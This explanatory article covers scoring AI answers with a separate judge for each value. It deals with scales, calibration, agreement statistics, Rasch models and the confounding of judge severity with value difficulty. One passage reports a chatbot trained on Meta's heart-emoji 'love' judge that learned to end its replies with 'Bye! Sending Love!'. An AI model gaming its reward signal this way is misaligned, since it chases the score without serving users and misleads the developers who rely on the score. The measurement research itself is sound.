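# Scoring AI answers for empathy, truthfulness and helpfulness with separate AI judges

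## What does it mean to give each value its own AI judge?

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares another AI system's answers. Developers use AI judges when human raters would be too slow or too expensive. For instance, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test of ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores for every answer and more than 10,000 judgements in total. Developers can use the scores to compare systems or to train a system to give answers that score high.

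Giving each value its own AI judge means that a different model scores each value. For example, an assistant that answers distressed people should be empathetic, truthful and helpful, so a developer can have one model score its answers for empathy, another for truthfulness and a third for helpfulness.

Suppose a customer writes to a phone company: "My mother died last week and I have to close her account. I can't face another phone call. Is there a fee?" The company's AI assistant replies: "I'm so sorry about your mother. You won't have to call anyone. Upload the death certificate on our website and we'll close the account within two days. There is no fee." The company actually takes ten days, but the rest of the reply is correct. The empathy judge gives the reply 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The truthfulness judge marks it false because of the two-day claim. The helpfulness judge gives it 2.3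 on a scale with no upper or lower limit.

### Kinds of judge and forms of score

In the example, a prompted language model scores empathy. This is a general-purpose model, of the kind that runs a chatbot, given written scoring instructions (a rubric). *EthicMind* (2026) prints a rubric for rating a chatbot's empathy from 1 to 10. The judge must ignore tone, relevance and ethical content, and may give 7 or above only to replies that go beyond polite acknowledgement. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) uses "LLM Judge" (LLM stands for large language model) to mean a model and its rubric together, so one model with two rubrics counts as two judges.

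A classifier decides whether the reply is true. Its developers trained it on labelled examples to sort answers into a few fixed classes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier called HHEM to detect unsupported claims in summaries, and counted a summary as factual if its score was above 0.5. A verdict of "false" therefore doesn't show how far below the cut-off a summary scored, whether 0.49 or 0.02. A classifier of this type also needs a text to check the answer against, which for the phone company would be its policy on closing accounts.

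The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, which has learned from people's preferences to give an answer a single number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same message, with a mark on the one that annotators preferred. Under the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

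P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

A reward of 2.3 is meaningful only when compared with other rewards from the same model. If another reply to the bereaved customer had a reward of 1.3, the model would predict a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the reply that scored 2.3. The prediction would be the same if both rewards were 100 points higher, because it depends only on the difference between them.

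Researchers often use "reward model" more loosely, for any judge that supplies scores in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. Its safety reward model is a classifier, because it was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

Over many answers, yes-or-no verdicts give a binary rate (the share of answers that pass), ratings and rewards give a mean, and comparisons give a win rate (the share of cases in which a system's answer beats a reference answer). Win rates depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare a small model's answers with the best-rated of four existing answers to each prompt. On honesty, the model won 29.2% of comparisons, tied 47.2% and lost 23.6%. On helpfulness, it won 56.5%, tied 6.3% and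 lost 37.1%. They report wins minus losses, which puts helpfulness (19.4 points) well ahead of honesty (5.6). Janiak and colleagues count a tie as a success, and by that rule honesty would lead by 76.4% to 62.8%. Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute the many ties on honesty to its being close to a yes-or-no matter, and to creative prompts that contain no facts to verify.

A single judge's ratings can conflict with its own comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rate answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where the model rated both answers equally but preferred one in the comparison. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the coarse scale, on which answers of different quality can both receive a 4. *Empathy-R1* (2025) deliberately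 discards even more detail, using a threshold to convert a reward model's continuous score to 0 or 1 before using it in training.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one judge assesses all the values in a single call. The judge in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) compares two candidate replies and picks the better one, or a tie, for each of empathy, relevance, coherence, informativeness and overall quality, and it returns all five verdicts in one structured output.

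A developer can also use one model with a separate prompt for each value. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model answer "yes" or "no" on six qualities, from honesty to verbosity. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Llama model one rubric for practical progress and another for emotional quality. They then trained a support assistant to prefer replies for which the lower of the two scores was highest.

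One judge per value goes further and changes the model as well. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe such a set-up at Meta, where three judges steered the training of a chatbot:

| Judge | Built on | Learned from | Learned to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Llama3-8B | 1 million replies from live use | Whether the user adds a heart emoji |
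| Helpfulness | Llama3-70B | Pairs of answers, compared by expert annotators | Which answer annotators prefer |
| Safety | Llama3-8B | Pairs of answers, annotated for safety violations | Which answer is safer |

The love judge returns a probability, while the helpfulness judge returns a Bradley-Terry reward. Han and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and love between 0 and 0.3. They also gave each judge its own set of prompts, so training did not have to add up three scores for the same reply. A developer who wants to report one overall figure for the reply to the bereaved customer does have to combine the scores.

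Finally, in a panel, every judge scores every value. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* used three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each scored all the answers on all four measures, and the mean of the three became the final score. A panel costs more, but it can help show whether a low score comes from the judge or from the answers. With one judge per value, a low average for truthfulness may mean that the answers are often false or that the truthfulness judge scores lower than others would on the same answers, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. *MEDIC* (2024) compared three judges with a clinician on three medical criteria. All three scored practicality lower than the clinician did, but one was slightly lenient on patient safety and risk mitigation. If each criterion had had only one judge, nobody could have told whether low scores came from a strict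 judge or a difficult criterion.

The judging setup can differ between training and testing. In an experiment in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), the small model GLM-4-9B supplied the empathy scores for training, and GPT-4o judged the finished system's written answers.

### Why developers separate the judges

The best reason to give each value its own judge is that each judge can be trained on data specific to that value. Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of replies in Meta's chatbot, and training a judge on a million logged replies provides information that no rubric could give a general-purpose model. Safety and helpfulness also require different data, as the two reward models of DeepSeek-R1 show.

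Developers also worry about the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression influences its scores for separate qualities. A judge that has just given the phone company's reply a 4 for kindness may be too lenient about the wrong number of days. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) mainly had language models judge one criterion at a time in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, though *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) leaves open whether the halo effect is stronger in AI judges than in trained people. The effect is a reason to use separate prompts more than separate models, because a fresh call to the same model already keeps one score from influencing the next. Even then, a kind tone may sway a judge that scores only truthfulness.

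Using a separate judge for each value can raise or lower the cost. Separate calls multiply the number of requests, but a specialised judge can be much cheaper to run than a large language model. Janiak and colleagues chose HHEM to judge summaries partly to avoid querying a language model several times. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with two classifier-like judges that return probabilities without explanations. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, and in most comparisons they were not significantly more accurate.

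### What a score can mean

A scale is ordinal if its numbers give only an order, and interval if equal steps also stand for equal differences, as on a thermometer. Empathy ratings appear to be ordinal. In the *EthicMind* rubric, the scores 1, 2 and 3 share one description ("cold, dismissive, robotic"), while 9 and 10 each have their own, so a one-point step hardly means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Averaging such ratings nonetheless treats them as interval. Bradley-Terry rewards have a stronger claim to being interval, since a one-point gap always stands for the same predicted odds, but only within one reward model.

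Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats when the same judge scores again or another judge takes over. Construct validity is the degree to which the score measures the quality it is named after. A judge can be reliable without being valid. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the love judge's mean score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of hearts. But users often add a heart when they end a conversation, and a chatbot trained hard to raise this judge's score began to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues warn that the score mainly captures positive tone, so reading it as a measure of empathy would be a mistake.

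The word "calibration" has two senses. Score calibration maps a judge's scores onto a reference scale, usually that of human raters. The three medical judges were consistently stricter than the human experts, and the researchers later calibrated them on 300 expert scores. Confidence calibration concerns whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The love judge's outputs need a correction before they can be read as probabilities, because Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with hearts in its training data from 0.1% to 10%. Without that correction, an output of 0.1 marks a fairly ordinary reply rather than one with a 10% chance of a heart, though the outputs can still work well for ranking replies.

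### Measuring agreement with people

There are also two kinds of agreement between a judge and human raters. Consistency means that they rank the answers in the same order with the same gaps between scores, while absolute agreement means that they give the same scores. For example, if people give three replies average empathy scores of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, and a judge gives them 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6, the judge is perfectly consistent with the raters. But its absolute agreement with them is poor, because each of its scores is 0.8 too high.

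The intraclass correlation (ICC) puts numbers on this. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers, and it has one form for each sense:

- ICC for consistency = answers / (answers + error)
- ICC for absolute agreement = answers / (answers + raters + error)

Here "answers" is the variance between the replies, "raters" is the variance from one rater being more severe than another, and "error" is the remaining variance. In the example, the replies contribute 0.16, the constant gap of 0.8 contributes 0.32, and there is no error. The ICC is 1 for consistency and 0.33 for absolute agreement. The ICC for absolute agreement depends heavily on how much the replies differ. If people had rated four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, it would have been 0.84 with the same gap of 0.8, so a high value does not rule out a severe or lenient judge.

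Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. In its common quadratic form the penalty is the square of the gap:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Researchers normally use weighted kappa for ratings in fixed categories, but the arithmetic also works on the three replies. The observed penalty is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. The penalty expected by chance, averaged over every pairing of a human score with a judge score, is 0.85, so kappa is 1 − 0.64/0.85, or about 0.25. A constant gap between the scores lowers kappa, as it does the ICC for absolute agreement, and the two measures are often close. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.73 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.74 between a judge and clinicians who scored the accuracy of citations, based on only 30 assessments.

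Ordinary correlation is a looser test than any of these because it isn't affected by how severely a judge scores or how widely it spreads its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, classifies correlations as measures of association, and kappa and the ICC as measures of reliability. In *MedGEN-Bench* (2025), a judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.63 and a weighted kappa of 0.60 with clinicians' ratings, but still differed from them by an average of 0.95 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

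Readers therefore need more than the label "ICC" to interpret a result. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical benchmark, rescales each rater's scores to the same mean and spread, then compares a panel of AI judges with clinicians using a consistency-type ICC. A panel that always scored 0.8 higher than the clinicians would get a perfect ICC of 1.

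## Why can scores from different judges not be compared or averaged as they stand?

The three scores for the phone company's reply (4 out of 5, "false" and 2.3) are obviously different kinds of score, so nobody would add them up. Mistakes are more likely when every judge returns a number in the same range, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 1, because the scores then look comparable but often aren't.

Scores from two judges can differ in four ways. They can have different units or ranges, so that a point doesn't mean the same thing or the scales have different endpoints. A lenient judge can score every answer higher by a constant amount, called an offset. Judges can also differ in spread, which is how far apart they score good and bad answers. The scores can differ in shape too, as when one judge's scores cluster at the top of the scale while another's are spaced evenly along it.

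### The four mismatches in practice

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* scored the same answers with seven automatic empathy evaluators. The table gives each evaluator's average scores for Llama-3.1-8B before any extra training. The everyday questions come from people with ordinary troubles, such as having packed all the forks before a takeaway meal. The verifiable questions have a correct answer, but the person asking also mentions having a hard time.

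| Evaluator | How it arrives at a number | Possible range | Everyday questions | Verifiable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Weighted average of five classes | 0 to 1 | 0.815 | 0.839 |
| Regression | Direct prediction of a score | No limits | 0.764 | 0.839 |
| Contrastive regression | The same, with extra training to push answers apart | No limits | 1.003 | 0.955 |
| Rescaled contrastive regression | The same, with narrower training targets and cut-offs at 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.841 | 0.824 |
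| Warmth score | Log-ratio from GPT-2, an older language model | No limits | 0.0094 | 0.0092 |
| GPT-4o | Rating from 1 to 5, converted | 0 to 1 | 0.646 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rating from 1 to 5, converted | 0 to 1 | 0.529 | 0.172 |

The same everyday answers score anywhere from 0.0094 to 1.003, depending on the evaluator. Some of this spread comes only from differences in unit and range. The regression evaluators were trained on human ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale, but their output isn't limited to that scale, and the contrastive training can push scores past 1. The paper therefore advises readers to compare scores only within one evaluator.

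Even when evaluators use the same range, their scores can't be compared as they stand. GPT-4o and the classifier both score empathy from 0 to 1, yet their scores are 0.17 apart on the everyday questions and 0.63 apart on the verifiable ones. GPT-4o scores the verifiable answers far lower than the everyday answers, while the classifier scores them slightly higher, so no conversion that keeps each evaluator's order could make their scores agree.

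On the everyday questions, GPT-4o scored three untuned models higher than Gemini did by a nearly constant offset (0.12, 0.13 and 0.11, or about half a point on the original 1-to-5 scale). On the verifiable questions, the difference almost disappeared, and it changed sign for two of the three models. So an offset measured on one kind of question may not hold for another.

A constant offset in one judge's scores does not change how systems rank. If an empathy judge scores every answer 0.8 too high, every system's average over empathy and one other value rises by 0.4. It does not affect training either, because only differences between rewards count there. The offset does matter when a developer compares a system's empathy score with its truthfulness score, or compares either with a fixed pass mark.

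Differences in spread between judges can change which version of a model ranks higher. With extra training for warmth, Llama's empathy score on the everyday questions rose by 0.024 according to the classifier, 0.093 according to GPT-4o and 0.164 according to the contrastive evaluator. If the warmer version also lost 0.05 on some truthfulness score, the sum of the two scores would fall by 0.026 with the classifier as empathy judge, but rise by 0.043 with GPT-4o and by 0.114 with the contrastive evaluator. Whether a developer kept the warmer version would then depend on which judge supplied the empathy score. In training, too, the score with the widest spread has the most influence on what the system learns.

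A difference in the shape of two judges' score distributions is the hardest mismatch to correct, because multiplying or adding a constant can't remove it. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had AI judges and clinical experts rate replies to people seeking support. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the replies an average of 4.967 out of 5 for safety. Since the ratings were whole numbers, at most 3.3% of the replies scored below 5. The experts' average for the same replies was 4.716, so up to 28% could have scored below 5. With so many replies rated 5, o4-mini's scores can hardly be used to distinguish a safe system from a very safe one.

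Win rates have a ceiling too, and they rise more slowly as they approach it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of one reward point over the reference gives a win rate of 73%, two points 88%, three points 95% and four points 98%. The first point of reward adds 23 percentage points to the win rate and the fourth adds only 3, so there is no fixed rate for converting one kind of score into the other. Ties also compress the scale. With 47% of honesty verdicts tied, as in the comparisons by Vári-Kakas and colleagues, wins minus losses can't exceed 53 percentage points.

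### A published average

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest*, combined scores of this kind into one figure. They developed a method for steering a language model towards all three qualities in the title, and tested it on several models, including Meta's Llama-2-7B:

| Value | Judge | Measure | Test prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
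| Helpfulness | GPT-4o | Win rate (WR) | Alpaca, general instructions | 98.0 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver-Dam-7B, a safety classifier | Share of unsafe answers (SS), where lower is better | BeaverTails, unsafe requests | 27.3 |
| Honesty | GPT-4o | Share of truthful answers times share of informative answers (TI) | TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | 98.9 |

The composite score subtracts the unsafe rate from the sum of the other two and divides by three:

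Avg = (WR + TI − SS) / 3 = (98.0 + 98.9 − 27.3) / 3 = 56.5

Kashyap and colleagues report this score as a percentage, but it runs from −33.3 to 66.7. A system would get the maximum with 100 for helpfulness, 100 for honesty and no unsafe answers. The untuned Llama model scored below zero, at −3.4. The 56.5% result is only about 10 points short of the maximum, but a reader could easily take it to be a little better than half. Counting safe answers instead of unsafe ones would turn the same result into 89.9. This part of the problem doesn't affect rankings, because the change would add 33.3 points to every system's score.

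A more serious problem is that the scores are in different units. The honesty score multiplies two rates, so if GPT-4o judges 90% of answers truthful and 90% informative, the score is 81, whereas a win rate of 90% counts as 90. The product equals the share of answers that are both truthful and informative only if the two qualities are unrelated. If half the answers are truthful and half are informative, the product is 25, but the share with both qualities could be anything from 0 to 50%.

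The value whose scores are most spread out has the most influence on the average. A rival method, H³Fusion, averages 30.9 on the same Llama model, from a win rate of 80.0, an unsafe rate of 28.8 and an honesty score of 41.7. The new method leads by 18.0 points on helpfulness, 1.5 on harmlessness and 57.2 on honesty. Honesty accounts for three quarters of the overall lead and harmlessness for 2%, although the formula gives all three values the same weight.

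Comparisons with the rival methods have two further weaknesses. Kashyap and colleagues copied the figures for the four methods that target all three values together from the original papers, so differences in judging or testing may explain part of any gap. Also, their method can write a separate answer for each value, and the 56.5 average combines measures that were each taken on the answer written for that value. When one shared answer had to satisfy all the judges, the average fell to 54.6, below the 55.1 copied for TrinityX, the strongest rival.

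The classifier may add its own offset. In a small human check, it flagged advice to recycle or compost kitchen waste as unsafe, but the human raters disagreed. If it makes such mistakes regularly, it overstates every system's unsafe rate.

Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They call the average "a coarse summary", mention its "differing scales and judges", and say they base their conclusions on the separate measures alongside it. But the abstract gives the 56.5% figure without this warning.

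### A false gap between two values

Even when all judges use the same 1-to-5 scale, separate judges can create a difference between values that human raters don't see. The ratings that Badawi and colleagues collected make it possible to check this, because four AI judges and the experts all rated both empathy and informativeness:

| AI judge | Empathy: experts | Empathy: AI judge | Informativeness: experts | Informativeness: AI judge |
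|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.03 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o | 3.96 | 4.78 | 3.95 | 4.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.99 | 4.70 | 3.96 | 4.07 |
| o4-mini | 3.99 | 4.57 | 3.96 | 3.82 |

Suppose a developer had used GPT-4o to score empathy and o4-mini to score informativeness. The replies would have scored 4.78 for empathy and 3.82 for informativeness, and the developer would probably have tried to make them more informative. The experts gave the same replies about 3.96 on both. The whole 0.96-point gap comes from the judges, because GPT-4o scored empathy 0.82 higher than the experts did and o4-mini scored informativeness 0.14 lower.

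The two sets of replies differ slightly because each AI judge skipped replies from its own family of models. This hardly matters here, since the experts' averages for the two values differ by less than 0.03 within either set.

If the developer had swapped the two judges, the gap would have been 0.16 instead of 0.96. Using one judge for both values would still have left a gap of 0.36 with GPT-4o or 0.75 with o4-mini. Relative to the experts, all four judges scored empathy more generously than informativeness, so a judge's severity can depend on the value it is scoring.

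The experts' own scores may not be comparable across scales either. The replies averaged 3.96 for both empathy and informativeness, but this doesn't show that they were as empathetic as they were informative, because a 4 may be easier to get on one scale than on the other.

### Judge severity and value difficulty

Researchers in educational testing have long had to separate a strict examiner from a hard question, and one of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied it to 17 open-weight models that rated news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence and relevance. In words, the equation is:

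log [P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = answer quality − judge severity − value difficulty − threshold k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a judge gives the higher of two neighbouring scores, for instance a 4 rather than a 3. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- Answer quality is how good the answer is, after allowing for everything else in the equation.
- Judge severity is how reluctant this judge is to give high scores.
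- Value difficulty is how hard it is to get a high score on this value, whoever judges.
- Threshold k is how hard the step from score k to the next one is, compared with the other steps on the scale.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the judge has a severity of 0.5, the value has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between scores 3 and 4 is 0.3. The right side is then 0.5, so if the judge gives a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 62%. For a judge with a severity of 1.5, the chance drops to 38%, although the answer is the same.

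In this equation, severity corresponds to an offset, and the thresholds account for part of the shape. On a scale that works properly, each threshold is higher than the one before. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. The thresholds were out of order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. This means that at least one point on the scale is never the most likely score for any comment, so that point doesn't work as a step. Agreement statistics did not reveal the fault, because the models agreed with one another fairly well on violence. But the equation has no term for spread. It assumes that all judges stretch the scale equally, so it fits a judge badly if that judge keeps its scores close to the middle.

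In the summary ratings, every judge scored every summary on all four qualities, so Cong and colleagues could estimate severity and difficulty separately. With one judge per value, this is impossible. Every empathy score comes from the empathy judge, so the equation for empathy always contains the same pair of terms:

answer quality − (severity of the empathy judge + difficulty of empathy) − threshold k

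Suppose the data show that the sum in brackets is 0.7. The judge may have a severity of 1.0 and empathy a difficulty of −0.3, or the two numbers may be the other way round. Both versions predict the same scores for every answer, so we cannot tell from the scores whether a strict judge scored an easy value or a lenient judge scored a difficult one.

Statisticians call two influences confounded when the data can't tell them apart. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, uses "the problem of one" for the confounding that arises whenever a study has only one rater, one essay question or one of anything else that could vary. More data of the same kind don't help. He gives the example of a testing company that defends its essay scoring with many high correlations, each based on a single essay question. The correlations are all too high for the same reason, so averaging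 them doesn't remove the error. Likewise, a developer can't remove the confounding by scoring a million more answers with the same three judges.

Brennan also discusses automated scoring engines, which closely resemble AI judges. An engine's scores depend on the sample of answers it learned from, and another sample might have produced different scores. The choice of training data therefore also affects the scores of a trained judge such as Meta's love judge, but this effect can't be detected from a single version of the judge.

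So far, the equation has given each answer a single quality for all values. That may be enough for summaries, but the phone company's reply was kind and partly false, so it needs separate qualities for empathy and truthfulness. Separate qualities make the scores harder to interpret, because high empathy scores may mean that the answers are empathetic, that the scale is easy or that the judge is lenient, and the truthfulness scores don't help us tell which.

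The testing literature calls such data disconnected. In Linacre's (2013) example from *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, persons A and B take items 1 and 2, persons C and D take items 3 and 4, and each person gets one item right. The four are equally able only if the two pairs of items are equally difficult, which can't be checked because nobody took items from both pairs. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs*, a guide to Rasch software, describes an exam in which each candidate answers one of seven prompts. If Mary scores higher than George, she may be more able or may have had an easier prompt.

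Analysts can get round this by assuming, for instance, that both groups of people are equally able on average. Linacre warns that such assumptions are partly arbitrary and will favour some people over others. Using raw scores also requires an assumption, because, as *Judging Plans and Facets* points out, it means treating all judges as equally severe. Anyone who compares unadjusted empathy and truthfulness scores makes the same assumption, and the ratings from the mental health study show how wrong it can be.

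### How overlap and human anchors separate the two

If two judges score the same answers on the same value, answer quality and value difficulty are the same for both. If they also share the same thresholds, subtracting one judge's equation from the other's leaves only the difference in severity. Suppose that severity and difficulty add up to 0.7 for empathy and 1.9 for truthfulness, and that the truthfulness judge is 1.0 more severe, based on answers both judges scored on the same value. The sums differ by 1.2, of which 1.0 comes from the judges' severity and 0.2 from the values' difficulty.

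Only some of the answers need scores from more than one judge. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all raters score one common set when most work gets only one rating. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* adds that this set should be large and include responses from the whole range of scores.

This calculation assumes that a judge is equally severe on every value, which was not true in the mental health ratings. Relative to the experts, GPT-4o was more lenient than o4-mini by 0.24 points on empathy but by 0.61 points on informativeness. A correction based on empathy alone would have been wrong for informativeness, so the judges need to overlap on each value. Sachdeva and Boudol allowed for this by adding a separate correction for every pair of model and question, and 30 of the 90 corrections were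 statistically significant.

The other solution is to anchor the AI judges to human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol first estimated the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions from human ratings alone. They then held these estimates fixed and used the models' ratings to estimate only severity and thresholds. This places each AI judge on the human scale. The judges don't have to rate the same comments as one another, because each rates comments that people have also rated. The developer with one judge per value would need people to score a sample of answers on every value.

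In the false-gap example, a developer using human anchors would subtract 0.82 from GPT-4o's empathy scores and add 0.14 to o4-mini's informativeness scores. These corrections are guaranteed to remove the gap on the replies used to calculate them, so a proper test would need new replies with new expert scores.

Adding a constant to one judge's scores will not always make them comparable with another's, because it can remove an offset but not a difference in spread. Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the AI ratings alone and shifted the human scale until the two matched on one question. The milder questions then had similar spacing on both scales, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale.

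Overlap and anchors also can't settle how empathetic an answer must be to match a given degree of truthfulness. If an answer's quality is separate for each value, high empathy scores could mean that the answers are empathetic or that the empathy scale is lenient, and even a full panel can't show which. A claim such as "this assistant is more empathetic than truthful" therefore always depends on someone's decision about what the scores on each scale should mean.

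### Comparisons that need no common scale

Developers can still draw some conclusions from one judge per value without any overlap or anchors. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* notes that a lack of connection between blocks of data has no effect on relative measures within a block. Within the empathy scores, the judge's severity and the difficulty of empathy are the same for every system, so they cancel out. The following comparisons remain valid:

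- Ranking several systems on one value, with one fixed judge and the same prompts.
- Following one system on one value over time, as long as the judge and its rubric don't change.
- Choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt on one value, as in training.
- Concluding that one system is better than another on every value, if it leads on each judge's scores.

The seven empathy evaluators illustrate the first of these. On the everyday questions, all seven scored the warmer version of Llama above the untuned one, though their estimates of the gain ranged from 0.0067 to 0.164. The steering method of Kashyap and colleagues illustrates the last. It improved on the untuned Llama model in helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so no average is needed to show the improvement.

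These comparisons still require a judge that treats all systems alike. A judge that favours its own model family would distort the ranking, which is why Badawi and colleagues left out the scores judges gave to related models. Scores bunched at the top of the scale can hide real differences, and a judge that measures the wrong quality will rank systems on that quality instead. If one system leads on empathy and another on truthfulness, the separate rankings can't show which system is better overall or which lead is larger.

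## In what ways do judges differ from one another?

The most thorough evidence on differences between AI judges comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Sunkavalli had models from four providers mark 2,377 student essays, three times each, after fixing the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Twelve models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, a national exam with a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays, each already marked by two trained raters. Marking essays is different from rating empathy, so the differences may well be larger or smaller among the phone company's judges.

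### Severity

On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge was 30 points above the human marks on average and the most severe was 189 points below them. That spread of 219 points would be almost 0.9 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Yet the correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would hardly have noticed any difference. The table shows five of the judges:

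| Judge | Brazilian essays: average gap from human marks (points out of 1,000) | Brazilian essays: correlation with human marks | English essays: average gap from human marks (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

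Trained human raters differ much less in severity than AI judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' average marks were at most 1% of the scale apart, while those of the most lenient and most severe AI judges were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven judges tend to span a wider range than two, but even by standard deviation, the AI judges varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

Differences in severity between the AI judges made up 16.7% of the variance in their marks for the Brazilian essays. Differences between essays made up 60.2%, and everything else 23.1%. These shares give a single mark from one judge an ICC of 0.72 for consistency with the other judges, but only 0.60 for absolute agreement. Asking the same judge again does not correct for its severity, because averaging its marks leaves that severity in place.

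A judge's severity depends on the task, so a developer can't look it up once and rely on it. Llama 3.3 was the most lenient judge of the Brazilian essays but slightly more severe than Sonnet 4.6 on the English ones. Rewording the rubric left the judges in nearly the same order in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56).

Which of two judges gives the higher score can depend on the value being scored. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash score 2,070 simulated runs in which an AI agent assisted a user over several days. Gemini gave higher scores for whether the agent's work was correct and well grounded (0.60 against 0.43 on a 0-to-1 scale), but Qwen gave higher scores for how far the user would trust the agent (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5).

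Differences in strictness may matter less when judges only have to count something. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, used two judges to score 6,000 pieces of advice. Claude Sonnet 4 was consistently stricter than GPT-5.2 on invented facts, harmful advice and sycophancy, which here meant helping with a user's plan without raising obvious concerns. But the two judges agreed almost perfectly (correlation 0.99) on how many missing facts about the user the advice pointed out.

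AI judges can be more lenient than people, in the measurement sense of giving higher scores. The nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol placed on a human scale of hatefulness all rated comments as more hateful than the median human rater did. All nine were especially ready to label a comment as hate speech overall, but most were reluctant to say that it dehumanised anyone or called for violence or genocide. Every model also rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its general severity would predict, while most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

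### Scale use

Some judges use so little of the scale that their scores barely separate good answers from bad ones. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two of the ten judges tested in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every quality they rated.

Other judges rarely use the top of the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev and Decider, the two cheap classifier-like judges. On one set of learners' essays, 36.3% of people's marks were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for each of the three language models and Jev, and 10.7% for Decider. o4-mini, by contrast, gave nearly every reply a 5 for safety, so a developer can't assume that AI judges all favour the same end of the scale.

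Sunkavalli also tested whether judges compress the scale by marking weak essays up and good essays down. A simple comparison with human marks can be misleading, because essays with very high marks include some that the human rater overrated, and any second opinion will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the AI judges with the other human rater. On two of the four sets of essays, all 11 judges were more severe on the good essays than on the weak ones. The pattern was absent on the third set and mostly reversed on the fourth. If an empathy judge compresses its scale, a real improvement in empathy will look smaller than it is.

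The nine models in the hate speech study had disordered scales even though they agreed fairly well with one another. On violence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. People can have similar trouble with a scale. The questionnaire's designers had already reduced the genocide question from five answers to two because the original steps did not work properly for human raters.

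### Halo and question order

Sunkavalli's judges marked five skills in each Brazilian essay in a single call, so their mark for one skill could influence their marks for the others (a halo effect). Without this effect, the differences between a judge's marks and a Rasch model's predictions should be largely uncorrelated across skills. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 for individual judges. So a judge that marked an essay higher than predicted on one skill tended to do the same on the others.

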